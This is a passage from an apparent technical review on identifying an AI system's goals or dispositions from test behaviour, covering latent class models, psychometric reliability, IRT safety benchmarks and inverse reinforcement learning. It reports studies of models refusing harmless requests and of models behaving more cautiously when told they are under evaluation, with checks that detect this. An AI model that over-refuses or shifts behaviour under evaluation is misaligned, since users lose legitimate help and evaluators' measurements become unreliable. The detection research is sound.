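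Allman and colleagues give a sufficient condition based on a theorem by Kruskal. Testers divide the items into three groups and treat all the answers to a group as one combined response. For each group they write a table of probabilities with one row per class and one column per possible response. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If every class has a positive share, the testers know r, and

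I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the data identify all the parameters, except for the labels of the classes. The analysis can find two kinds of system, but testers must decide which one to call "minimises time" by comparing its behaviour with what that goal predicts.

Take a large population of route planners, half of which minimise time and half distance. Each makes occasional errors. The battery has three groups, each with one journey on which a detour is faster but longer than the main road:

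| Group | Chance of detour, time-minimiser | Chance of detour, distance-minimiser | Kruskal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |

With r = 2, the Kruskal ranks must add up to at least 6, and they do. If we replace journey C with one on which the main road is both faster and shorter, both kinds of planner take the detour with probability 0.05. The two rows of the table for that journey are then identical, so its Kruskal rank falls to 1 and the sum falls to 5.

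Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so a sum of 5 does not by itself prove that identification fails, but here it does fail. On journeys A and B, half the planners take each detour and 41% take both. A different population would produce the same figures if 40% of its planners took each detour with probability 0.99 and the other 60% did so with probability 0.17. Journey C cannot separate the two populations here, whereas with the original journey C, 36.5% of the first population would take all three detours, compared with 39.1% of the second if it treated C as it treats A and B.

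The delivery company's 200 journeys are even worse, because time-minimisers and distance-minimisers behave alike on all of them. Every way of grouping the journeys therefore gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

A few well-chosen items can be enough. For two-way choices, Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 items "generically" identify r classes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five items are therefore enough for four goals, and 21 for a thousand. "Generically" means that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible parameters, so Allman and colleagues argue that data analysts are unlikely to meet them. This is less reassuring for goals, because a planner's response probabilities are not drawn at random. Training that rewards the same routes under every goal pushes planners towards the exceptions.

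Deterministic planners are exceptional in another way. On a given journey, such a planner always takes the same route for a given goal, so if there are four goals and only two routes, at least two goals must lead to the same route. Five journeys divided into groups of two, two and one therefore have ranks that sum to at most 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, but the condition requires 10. Adding a sixth journey can raise the sum to 12 if, in each pair of journeys, the four goals lead to four different combinations of routes.

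### Goals with several parts

A planner may optimise for time, fuel, both or neither, and giving each combination its own class soon becomes unwieldy as goals are added. Educational testers face the same problem with skills, so they use cognitive diagnosis models, which describe each test-taker by a list of attributes that are present or absent. A Q-matrix, with one row per item and one column per attribute, records which attributes each item requires. In the DINA model, a test-taker needs every required attribute to pass an item reliably. The slipping rate is how often test-takers with all the required attributes fail the item, and the guessing rate is how often those missing at least one pass it.

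Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that data from a population identify the error rates and the share of each attribute profile exactly when the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

- It is complete, meaning that for each attribute some item requires that attribute and no other.
- At least three items require each attribute.
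- After testers set aside one single-attribute item for each attribute, no two columns of the remaining matrix are the same.

The theorem assumes that every possible profile occurs in the population.

To apply this to the planners, suppose that all of them avoid extra distance unless a detour saves enough of something they care about. Taking the detour counts as a pass. The following battery meets all three conditions:

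| Journey | What the detour saves | Requires concern for time | Requires concern for fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much time | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Much fuel | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Much time | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A little of each | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Much fuel | 0 | 1 |

Journeys 1 and 2 make the set complete, and each attribute is required by three journeys. The time and fuel columns differ across journeys 3 to 5, where time reads 1, 1, 0 and fuel reads 0, 1, 1. Four journeys could not be enough. Two would be needed to make the set complete, so the other two would both have to require both attributes for each attribute to be required three times. The time and fuel columns would then match across those two journeys.

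A longer battery can still fail. Suppose it has ten journeys: journeys 1 and 2, and eight like journey 4. This battery is complete and each attribute is required by nine journeys, but the Q-matrix columns are identical once journeys 1 and 2 are removed. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 test-takers on a Q-matrix of this form and found two sets of estimates with exactly the same log-likelihood, −571,659.1708. The guessing rates for the first two items were 0.20 and 0.20 in one set and 0.32 and 0.05 in the other, and the profile shares also differed slightly. The same thing happened with 200 test-takers, so sample size was not the cause.

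Losing completeness is worse. If every journey is like journey 4, a planner stays on the main road whether it weighs only time, only fuel or neither. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) notes that an incomplete DINA battery merges some classes in this way, so their separate shares can never be identified, not even generically.

In this notation, the 200 original journeys are 200 rows of zeros, because a planner takes the main road whatever its goal is. Gu and Xu prove that deleting such rows never affects whether the DINA model is identifiable, and deleting them here would leave the company with no tests.

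### Identifying a population and classifying one system

Both sets of theorems give conditions under which testers could learn what share of a population of planners has each goal and how planners with that goal behave. The delivery company instead wants to know the goal of its one planner.

Success with the first task does not guarantee success with the second. Gu and Xu consider a complete DINA battery whose slipping and guessing rates are already known. Each test-taker's profile is identifiable because different profiles give different response probabilities. But with a fixed number of items, testing more people never makes any one person's classification reliable. If both error rates are 0.2, testers who judge from a single journey whether a planner cares about time will be wrong in 20% of cases, even if they have already examined a million other planners. Using the majority result from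 three such journeys reduces the error to about 10%, and using eleven reduces it to about 1%.

Repeated runs can sometimes replace extra test items. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) compares two populations on one yes-or-no item. In the first, half the members answer yes with probability 3/4 and half with probability 1/4. In the second, half always answer yes and half never do. One answer from each member gives 50% yes in both cases, but several independent answers from each member would tell the populations apart. But a deterministic planner gives the same answer on every run, including when it makes an error, so repeated runs cannot show whether an answer reflects its goal or a mistake.

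### When the data needed are out of reach

An identifiable quantity can still be impractical to estimate. Statisticians call it weakly identified when the response probabilities barely change as the quantity changes. In the worked case with three detours, testers would need about 90 planners to detect the difference between the two populations at two standard errors. If the goals led to detours with probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46 rather than 0.9 and 0.1, the difference between the corresponding populations would be a thousand times smaller, and testers would need about 90 million planners.

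Gordon and colleagues show how the data needed to identify hidden classes grows with the number of classes, assuming that any two classes' response probabilities differ by at least ζ on every item. Identifying k classes then takes at least 2k − 1 items, and the number of test-takers their method needs grows as (1/ζ) raised to a power proportional to k. They also prove that no method can do much better across most of the range of ζ. Each additional goal on the list therefore multiplies the number of test-takers needed, by a larger factor when the goals predict similar behaviour.

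*CurveShift* (2026), a study of progress in AI agents, tested whether newer agents do better on hard tasks than their general ability would predict. One parameter in its model measured this advantage, and another measured how strongly hard tasks discriminate between weak and strong agents. Because the newer agents were also more able, raising either parameter explained much the same results, so the data identified the two only weakly. Many combinations of the two fit almost equally well, and the study rejected this version of the model. Including strong older agents or weak newer ones would have helped separate the two explanations.

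### What carries over to a single narrow system

For one planner, the requirements are simpler if testers already know how a planner with each candidate goal would respond, because they then have no shares, slipping rates or guessing rates to estimate. The battery identifies the goal among the candidates exactly when no two candidates give the same response probabilities on every item. For example, a single journey with slow traffic on the main road can distinguish the goal of minimising time from the goal of minimising distance. In the DINA model, completeness is still necessary and is now sufficient. The other two conditions are needed only to estimate unknown rates and shares.

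Testers might derive that knowledge from a theory of how planners pursue goals, or learn it from other planners and hope that the new one resembles them. They also have to assume that their list of candidate goals is complete. Kruskal's condition takes the number of classes as given, and a planner with an unlisted goal may behave exactly like one with a listed goal.

The assumption of independent responses is especially doubtful for narrow systems, because their tasks have so much in common. Suppose every planner in a population minimises time, but half of them have an old map without the ring road. On three journeys where the ring road is the fast detour, half the planners take it every time and half never do. A latent class analysis would find two equal classes that look like time-minimisers and distance-minimisers. Testers can reduce this risk by putting all the ring-road journeys into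 one group, since Kruskal's condition needs independence only between the three groups, not within them. Testers who treated the three answers of a single planner with the old map as independent would count one missing road as three pieces of evidence that the planner minimises distance.

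## Do consistent scores show that a test measures a disposition?

The planner with the old map avoids the ring road on every journey because of its map, not its goal. Consistent answers alone do not show what a test measures. Psychologists call a test reliable if its scores are consistent, and valid if the scores reflect the attribute testers want to measure.

### Reliability and validity

Classical test theory treats every score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores across systems that comes from true differences between them:

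reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose the error variance is 0.25. If the true variance between systems is 1, reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.80. If the systems are much more alike, with a true variance of only 0.05, reliability falls to 0.05/0.30 = 0.17. Each score still has a standard error of 0.5, so the test is as precise as before, but it now ranks the systems badly. To get back to 0.80, testers would need to cut the error variance to 0.0125, which takes twenty times as many independent answers from each system. For four deterministic planners that return the same 200 routes, both variances are zero, so reliability is 0/0, which is undefined.

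Validity is harder to express as a number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his co-authors, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. By this definition, the 200 journeys are not a valid test of the planner's goal, since a planner with a different goal could produce the same results.

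A valid test can also have low reliability. If every cup of tea in a room is at nearly the same temperature, a good thermometer will rank them poorly, even though temperature still causes its readings.

### The reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that psychologists use "reliable" in two senses that can conflict. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it nearly always replicates, while researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable if it ranks people consistently.

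In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. A large replication project reproduced this effect in every attempt. Yet when researchers measure the effect twice in the same people, the two sets of scores often agree poorly, as *Reliability and statistical power* explains. Hedge and colleagues had students repeat seven well-known tasks after three weeks and found low reliability in many of them.

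Variance between individuals raises reliability but makes an average effect harder to detect. In an invented example, 50 people are slower by 60 milliseconds on average, and the error in each person's score has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If people's true effects have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, reliability is 0.80 and the average effect is 9.5 standard errors from zero. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, reliability drops to 0.20, but the average effect is 19 standard errors from zero.

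Researchers can sometimes fix low reliability by redesigning the task. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that redesigned decision-conflict tasks, which encouraged people to process the conflicting information, measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each. Poor reliability also makes differences between groups look smaller (*Clarifying the reliability paradox*).

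Someone testing a single narrow system is usually in the experimenter's position. If ten copies of a planner all leave the main road when traffic slows, the testers have learned something about the planner's disposition, even though they cannot rank the copies.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar made the related point that statistics about how individuals differ need not describe any one of them. Suppose that, among route planners from ten companies, those with better maps find routes that are both faster and more economical. Planners that save more time will then tend to save more fuel. But any one planner may burn the most extra fuel on the journeys where it saves the most time, because it saves time by taking longer detours. The pattern across individuals is sure to match the pattern within each one only under strong conditions, such as every individual following the same process and that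 process staying the same over time.

### How a narrow range of answers can raise a reliability coefficient

Testers cannot see true scores, so they have to estimate reliability from the answers. A common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the k items of a questionnaire vary together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose each item's variance across respondents has a part s that all the items share and a part u specific to that item. The formula then simplifies to α = ks/(ks + u). The table gives invented values for a six-item questionnaire.

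| Case | s | u | Standard deviation of an item | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range of answers | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Half the range, both parts shrink equally | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Half the range, the shared part shrinks more | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Half the range, the item-specific part shrinks more | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

A narrower range of answers can therefore lower alpha, raise it or leave it alone. It rises when respondents stop distinguishing between items.

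In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found inflated alpha values of this kind in an audit of 37 language models. They gave each model the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and asked it to complete a 68-item work survey as each person would. Alpha in this study therefore describes variation across the 100 people played by one model rather than across models. On a typical item, the models' answers were about half as spread out as the employees'. Alpha was higher than the human value in 79% of model-subscale combinations, with a median difference of +0.05.

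Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the inflation to the narrow range, but they did not test this, and the table shows that a narrow range is not enough to cause it. The models must also have treated different items too much alike, and other results in the audit suggest that they did. In the models' answers, 67% of pairs of subscales that should measure different things were too closely related to count as distinct, compared with 33% in the employees' answers. One possible explanation in the paper is that a model reduces a profile to a single impression, such as "hardworking", and answers every item to match.

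The models also answered consistently across repeated runs. The researchers gave 31 of them the same 30 profiles 20 times, and the median reliability was 0.87, above the published human figure of 0.78. Yet a simple classifier could tell the models' answers from human ones almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.99. The researchers also used the models' answers to fit a formula for predicting employees' work performance from their attitudes and engagement. For real employees, the formula was less accurate on average than predicting the mean score for everyone.

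### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

A more direct way to check validity is to compare what a model reports about itself with what it does. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each one with a practical task: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas.

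Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as people do, but many changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. One version of Qwen 2.5 kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Scores on different questionnaires were related as theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism scores across models. But the scores failed to predict behaviour. Models that looked less biased on the sexism and racism questionnaires tended to show more bias in their letters or recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

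The mismatch might arise because psychologists designed these questionnaires for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales, each with an alpha of at least 0.930 across models. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five traits.

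The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings cannot explain this low figure, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters found it much more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though its interval also included zero. Contreras concludes that "internal reliability is not evidence of validity".

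Both studies compare different models at a single point in time. By Molenaar's argument, they therefore don't show whether one model's answers would change when its behaviour does.

### Whether a safety benchmark measures one disposition

Safety benchmarks test behaviour directly instead of relying on self-description, for example by prompting a model for help with a crime and checking whether it refuses. The score may still combine several dispositions. Stewart and colleagues examined 81 models' results on HELM Safety, a suite of tests from Stanford. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item (the average pass rates were between 92% and 94%), so there was too little variation to analyse.

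On the fourth, HarmBench, the pass rate was 67%. The researchers fitted IRT models with different numbers of latent traits to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes (lower is better). The best one-trait model scored 0.322, while a model with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258. The copyright items may need their own trait because passing them depends on what an AI system has memorised as well as on whether it refuses. Even without those items, two traits predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293).

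Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed a larger set of 192 language models and 5,067 items from eight benchmarks, after removing 188 items with no valid answers or no variation across models. They estimated each model's trait on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few dimensions that would account for the correlations between benchmarks. Three factors explained 77% of the variance between models, while a single factor explained 47%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they have not validated these names and say that the data cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the effects of these refusals on a model's score would partly cancel out in an average over all eight benchmarks.

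Factor analysis can find only dimensions along which the models differ. If every model had a disposition to the same degree, factor analysis would not detect it, however strong it was.

Systems with the same estimated traits can also behave quite differently. The 134 models in the factor analysis form 8,911 pairs, and in 41 of these pairs a 40-item test could not separate the two models on any benchmark. The models in those 41 pairs still got different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. This is consistent with IRT, in which θ determines only how likely a system is to pass each item. Two systems that each have a 0.88 probability of passing each item, independently of each other, would disagree on about 21% of items (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). But the differences are not just noise, because when the researchers collected answers to 500 items again from 16 model services,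 they could correctly identify 13 of the 14 distinct models from the pattern of answers.

A model's behaviour can also change while its results stay consistent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They checked whether each model's pattern of passes and failures was plausible for its estimated θ, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. The check flagged 90% of the runs in which the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, but 35% of those in which it applied to every item. A model that is more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these runs.

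### How far to trust the estimates

Human test data usually cover thousands of people, whereas AI benchmarks have thousands of items and perhaps a hundred AI models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to study the effect of this difference, so that each estimate could be compared with the value that generated the data. The study took realistic item properties and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and ran 18,000 conditions with three item response theory (IRT) models and four estimation methods. The classical methods could become too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item properties when there were few AI models, or when the AI models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

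Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this problem in their own data. They split their models into two halves, estimated each item's discrimination separately in each half, and selected the 25 most discriminating items from the first. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors that discouraged extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An item can therefore seem to discriminate well partly because of which models were tested.

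### Traits defined by comparison with other systems

Besides sample size, Voudouris and colleagues object to what they call data-driven IRT, in which testers infer abilities and difficulties together from a table of passes and failures. A high difficulty means only that many of the systems failed the item, and a high ability means only that a system passed items that others tended to fail. Two items can have the same difficulty for different reasons. The estimates also change when testers add stronger systems or remove weaker ones, although a system's disposition cannot depend on which other systems they chose to test.

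Part of this shift comes only from the scale's arbitrary zero, which testers can fix with anchor items. It is harder to remove the pool's effect on whether an item's difficulty can be measured. If every system in the pool passes an item, the item could be slightly easy or extremely easy. Fonseca Rivera, Voudouris and colleagues accept in an online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that future models will need a new calibration.

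Voudouris and colleagues do not think that IRT itself is at fault. Psychologists who study working memory can predict from theory which recall tasks will be harder, then use a statistical model to refine the measurement. AI evaluators could do the same by counting the reasoning steps in a problem, or by asking experts to rate it, before any system attempts it. The written rubric behind the band model is one attempt at this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes another approach, in which researchers used human performance to set the difficulty of items and then scored language models on that basis. Difficulty then no longer depends on other AI systems, but it does depend on people, who may find different things hard. Ratings by language models have a similar weakness, because the raters may overlook the same things as the systems under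 test.

### What this means for narrow systems

These audits and benchmark studies all tested general language models. The findings about questionnaires have little direct bearing on a route planner, which cannot describe itself. But the arithmetic of reliability and the distinction between consistency and validity apply to any system.

Finding a comparison group is harder for narrow systems. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies IRT to game-playing AI by treating each video game as an item and each AI method as a test-taker. This works if researchers can train a method separately on every game, but the resulting trait belongs to the method, not to any one trained player. A finished chess program cannot play other games. It could be compared with other chess programs, but if developers have trained them all in similar ways, their true variance may be small and will not reflect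 any disposition they share.

However, a narrow system's conditions are often easy to describe without reference to other systems. The delivery company can measure the delay on the main road in minutes, whereas there is no such unit for how tempting a request is to a chatbot. The company can increase the delay step by step and record the delay at which the planner switches to the ring road. This would measure a disposition, in the sense of Voudouris and colleagues, without a second planner. To infer the planner's goal from that switching point, the company would also need to assume something about how the planner turns a goal into choices.

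## What do an optimiser's choices reveal about its reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies the reward function and a system learns which actions earn the most reward. An IRL method works backwards from the actions, so it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the system turns a reward function into choices. The delivery company might assume that its planner always finds the best route, or that it sometimes makes mistakes, but less often when they would lose more reward. How much the company can learn from a record of journeys depends heavily on which of these is true.

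Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who uses IRL to imitate a skilled demonstrator can use any reward function that helps, whereas someone who uses it to understand an agent's motives needs one that captures them faithfully. Evaluators who ask about a system's goal are in the second group, so their task is more demanding.

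### Many reward functions for one policy

Researchers usually describe the system's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

- a set of states, such as a van's position and the traffic around it
- a set of actions, such as the roads it can take next
- the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such step
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1

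A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted total of the rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, and an optimal policy maximises the expected return from every state. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found that it is large. The set always includes the function that gives zero reward at every step, because every policy then earns the same total. Any other constant reward is also in the set if the process never ends. If the process can end, a constant reward favours policies that take more steps when it is positive and fewer when it is negative.

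Ng and Russell suggested preferring candidate reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the zero function and produces a definite answer. But a planner's actual goal may not be the one with the widest margin.

### Potential shaping

Some reward functions look very different but always lead to the same choices. In 1999, Ng and two co-authors described a way to construct them, called potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the process ends, and changes the reward to

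R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the journey where the main road takes 12 minutes and the ring road 15, each route can be split into two steps. The original reward is minus the number of minutes. The example uses γ = 1 and a potential of 10 at the depot, −20 on the main road, 30 on the ring road and 0 at the address.

| Step | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
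| Depot to main road | −5 | −20 − 10 = −30 | −35 |
| Main road to address | −7 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 13 |
| **Total by main road** | **−12** | **−10** | **−22** |
| Depot to ring road | −9 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 11 |
| Ring road to address | −6 | 0 − 30 = −30 | −36 |
| **Total by ring road** | **−15** | **−10** | **−25** |

Under the shaped function, the main road still has the highest total, by 3, even though the rewards for individual steps seem to favour driving onto the ring road and penalise the main road. The potentials along the way cancel, because each is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Only the depot's potential remains, and it lowers every route's total by the same 10. An evaluator who recovered the shaped function from a planner's choices could easily mistake it for a preference for ring roads.

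### Perfect choosers and noisy choosers

Skalse and colleagues' framework, in which a source of data divides reward functions into classes that it cannot separate, makes it possible to compare behavioural models. Skalse and colleagues worked out these classes for a system that always chooses optimally and for one that is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that it takes each action with probability proportional to

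e^(βQ(s, a))

The number β sets how closely the choices follow the values. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimisation.

An optimal policy that gives every best action some probability reveals only which actions are best in each state. Any reward function with the same best actions fits the policy equally well, no matter how much better those actions are than the others.

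A Boltzmann-rational policy reveals much more. It determines the reward function except for potential shaping and what the paper calls S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If turning onto the main road leads to clear traffic half the time and a jam half the time, rewards of −10 for clear traffic and −20 for a jam produce the same behaviour as −15 for both.

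The optimiser's choices still don't reveal potential shaping, because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' values. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this type of result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, using a model closely related to the Boltzmann model.

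On the journey in the table of routes, perfect planners that minimise time, distance or fuel would all take the main road every time. Three Boltzmann-rational planners with these goals would choose noisily, and β can be set for each so that it takes the main road on 80% of runs. The table below gives the expected results of 1,000 runs of this journey with those settings.

| What the planner minimises | Main road | Ring road | Side streets |
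|---|---|---|---|
| Time (12, 15 and 19 min) | 800 | 176 | 24 |
| Distance (6, 9 and 7 km) | 800 | 11 | 189 |
| Fuel (0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 litres) | 800 | 59 | 141 |

The planners differ only in their mistakes. A time-minimiser seldom takes the side streets, because they add seven minutes, while a distance-minimiser takes them fairly often, because they add only one kilometre. The company could therefore tell the three goals apart with a journey on which the same route is best for all of them.

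The real planner always returns a single route, which reveals even less than the theorem about optimal policies suggests. That theorem assumes that the system sometimes takes each of its best actions. If two routes are equally good and the planner always picks the first on its list, the testers cannot distinguish a tie from a preference. Skalse and Abate prove that such policies don't even identify the full set of optimal policies. Optimal behaviour also reveals little about states that the planner never enters, because the rewards there can take almost any value that doesn't make those states worth entering.

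### Why noise carries information

For a choice between two options, the Boltzmann model reduces to a formula like the one in item response theory. If the better option is worth Δ more than the other, the system takes it with probability σ(βΔ). The gap Δ corresponds to the difference between ability and difficulty, and β to the item's discrimination. If the system takes the better option with observed frequency p, an evaluator can estimate βΔ as ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives both the direction and strength of the preference.

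With moderate noise, estimating Δ takes few observations. The third column below gives the number of independent choices needed to estimate Δ with a standard error of 10%, calculated from the Fisher information and assuming the evaluator already knows β.

| βΔ | Share of choices for the better option | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 10,100 |
| 2 | 88% | 238 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

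At βΔ = 10 the system deviates about once in 22,000 choices, so the last figure is only a rough guide because it rests on a single expected deviation. With no noise, the system always picks the better option, and the evaluator learns only which option has the higher reward. A system that chooses almost at random also reveals little about its reward function. Low noise does have the advantage that a single run reliably shows which option the system takes.

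Skalse and colleagues found the same contrast when someone compares two sequences of steps and picks the better one. If the comparisons have Boltzmann noise and cover all possible sequences, including single steps, they determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Noiseless comparisons of the same sequences determine, at best, the reward function except for its scale, and in some environments they determine little more than the order of the rewards.

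When outcomes are uncertain, an optimiser's choices depend on the relative gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 under one function and 0, 1 and 1.5 under another. Both functions rank the outcomes the same way. But an even chance of the best or the worst outcome is worth 1.5 under the first function and 0.75 under the second, while the middle outcome is worth 1 under both, so only an optimiser with the first function would choose the gamble over the middle outcome.

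This example also suggests a way to measure how strongly a system prefers one outcome to another when its choices contain no noise. If an evaluator gradually raises the chance of the best outcome, the first optimiser will start to accept the gamble when that chance passes one third, and the second when it passes two thirds. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless choices between all such gambles determine the reward function up to its units and a restricted form of potential shaping. This method helps only if the system can take account of uncertain outcomes, which a planner that receives one fixed speed for each road cannot do.

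Noise is useful because it makes behaviour vary with the reward function, and other departures from optimal choice can do the same. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a driver whose speed preference is unknown. If the driver is far-sighted, they merge and stay in lane whatever speed they prefer. If the driver is short-sighted, they do this only if they prefer to go slowly, and otherwise start to overtake. The short-sighted driver's choices therefore reveal the preference, even without any randomness.

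Chan and colleagues tested nine planning methods, one rational and eight biased, in 20 small random environments with ten states and two actions. Each simulated chooser had one of 64 possible reward functions. The researchers gave an inference procedure the correct model of the chooser's bias and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward function. With 30 observed steps, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses could, at some setting, lead to better inference than rational choice did. Optimism about uncertain outcomes gave the best results, followed by a tendency to treat all the possible results of an action as almost equally likely, then Boltzmann noise.

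They also proved that Boltzmann choice can be "arbitrarily more informative" than perfect rationality. An imperfect narrow system may therefore reveal more about its goal than a perfect one, but only to an evaluator who understands how it errs.

### What the evaluator has to assume

The theorem about Boltzmann-rational policies assumes unlimited data and exactly this form of noise. If β is unknown, the frequencies reveal only the product βΔ, so a weak preference in a low-noise system can produce the same frequencies as a strong preference in a noisy one. Not knowing β is often harmless, because Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value only rescales the inferred reward function, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. The planners in the 1,000-run table would remain distinguishable, since an unknown β does not affect the ratio between the time gaps of three and seven minutes.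 But β must be the same in all states. If the planner's choices are noisier at some junctions than at others, the gaps at different junctions are not comparable.

Errors about the form of the noise are more serious. Suppose the planner, whatever its goal, picks one of the two worse routes at random on 20% of runs, so each appears about 100 times in 1,000 runs. An evaluator using the Boltzmann model would correctly conclude that the main road is best, but would also conclude that the other two routes are equally good, which is wrong for all three goals. According to Skalse and Abate, an evaluator using the Boltzmann model will correctly identify the best actions whenever the system's most probable actions are the best ones, but a wrong β is the only error that preserves the full ranking of policies.

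The assumption of perfect optimisation is even more fragile. Under this model, every action the system takes must be optimal, so a single slip onto the ring road would imply that the ring road is as good as the main road. Skalse and Abate show that the model is not robust to any form of misspecification.

Less intuitively, they also show that the inferred reward function can be far from the true one even if the evaluator's value for the discount factor, γ, is very close to the system's. The likely reason is that the potentials in the formula for potential shaping cancel only at the discount factor the system uses. If a state has a potential of 5,000, an error of 0.01 in γ leaves 50 units of reward uncancelled each time the system enters it. Small errors about where actions lead can also result in an inferred reward function that is far from the true one. These are worst cases, and an evaluator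 with good reason to expect modest rewards could exclude many of them.

Finite data cause the most difficulty when preferences are very weak or very strong. Skalse and Abate prove that, under any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, some nearly identical policies come from completely opposed reward functions. Their proof uses rewards so small that the system is almost indifferent, which they consider an unlikely case. For a low-variance system, the difficulty comes from strong preferences. The system chooses the better option more than 99.99% of the time whether βΔ is 10 or 20, so a tiny error in the measured frequency could double the inferred strength.

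Chan and colleagues found that treating systematically biased choosers as merely noisy sometimes made inferences about their reward functions less accurate than the prior. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength worked better than one that treated the bias as noise.

### Can behaviour separate a goal from the method of pursuing it?

Results on discounting suggest that it would be difficult for an evaluator to learn the behavioural model from the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe an agent that can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30). The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, which is worth 0. After the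 purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better.

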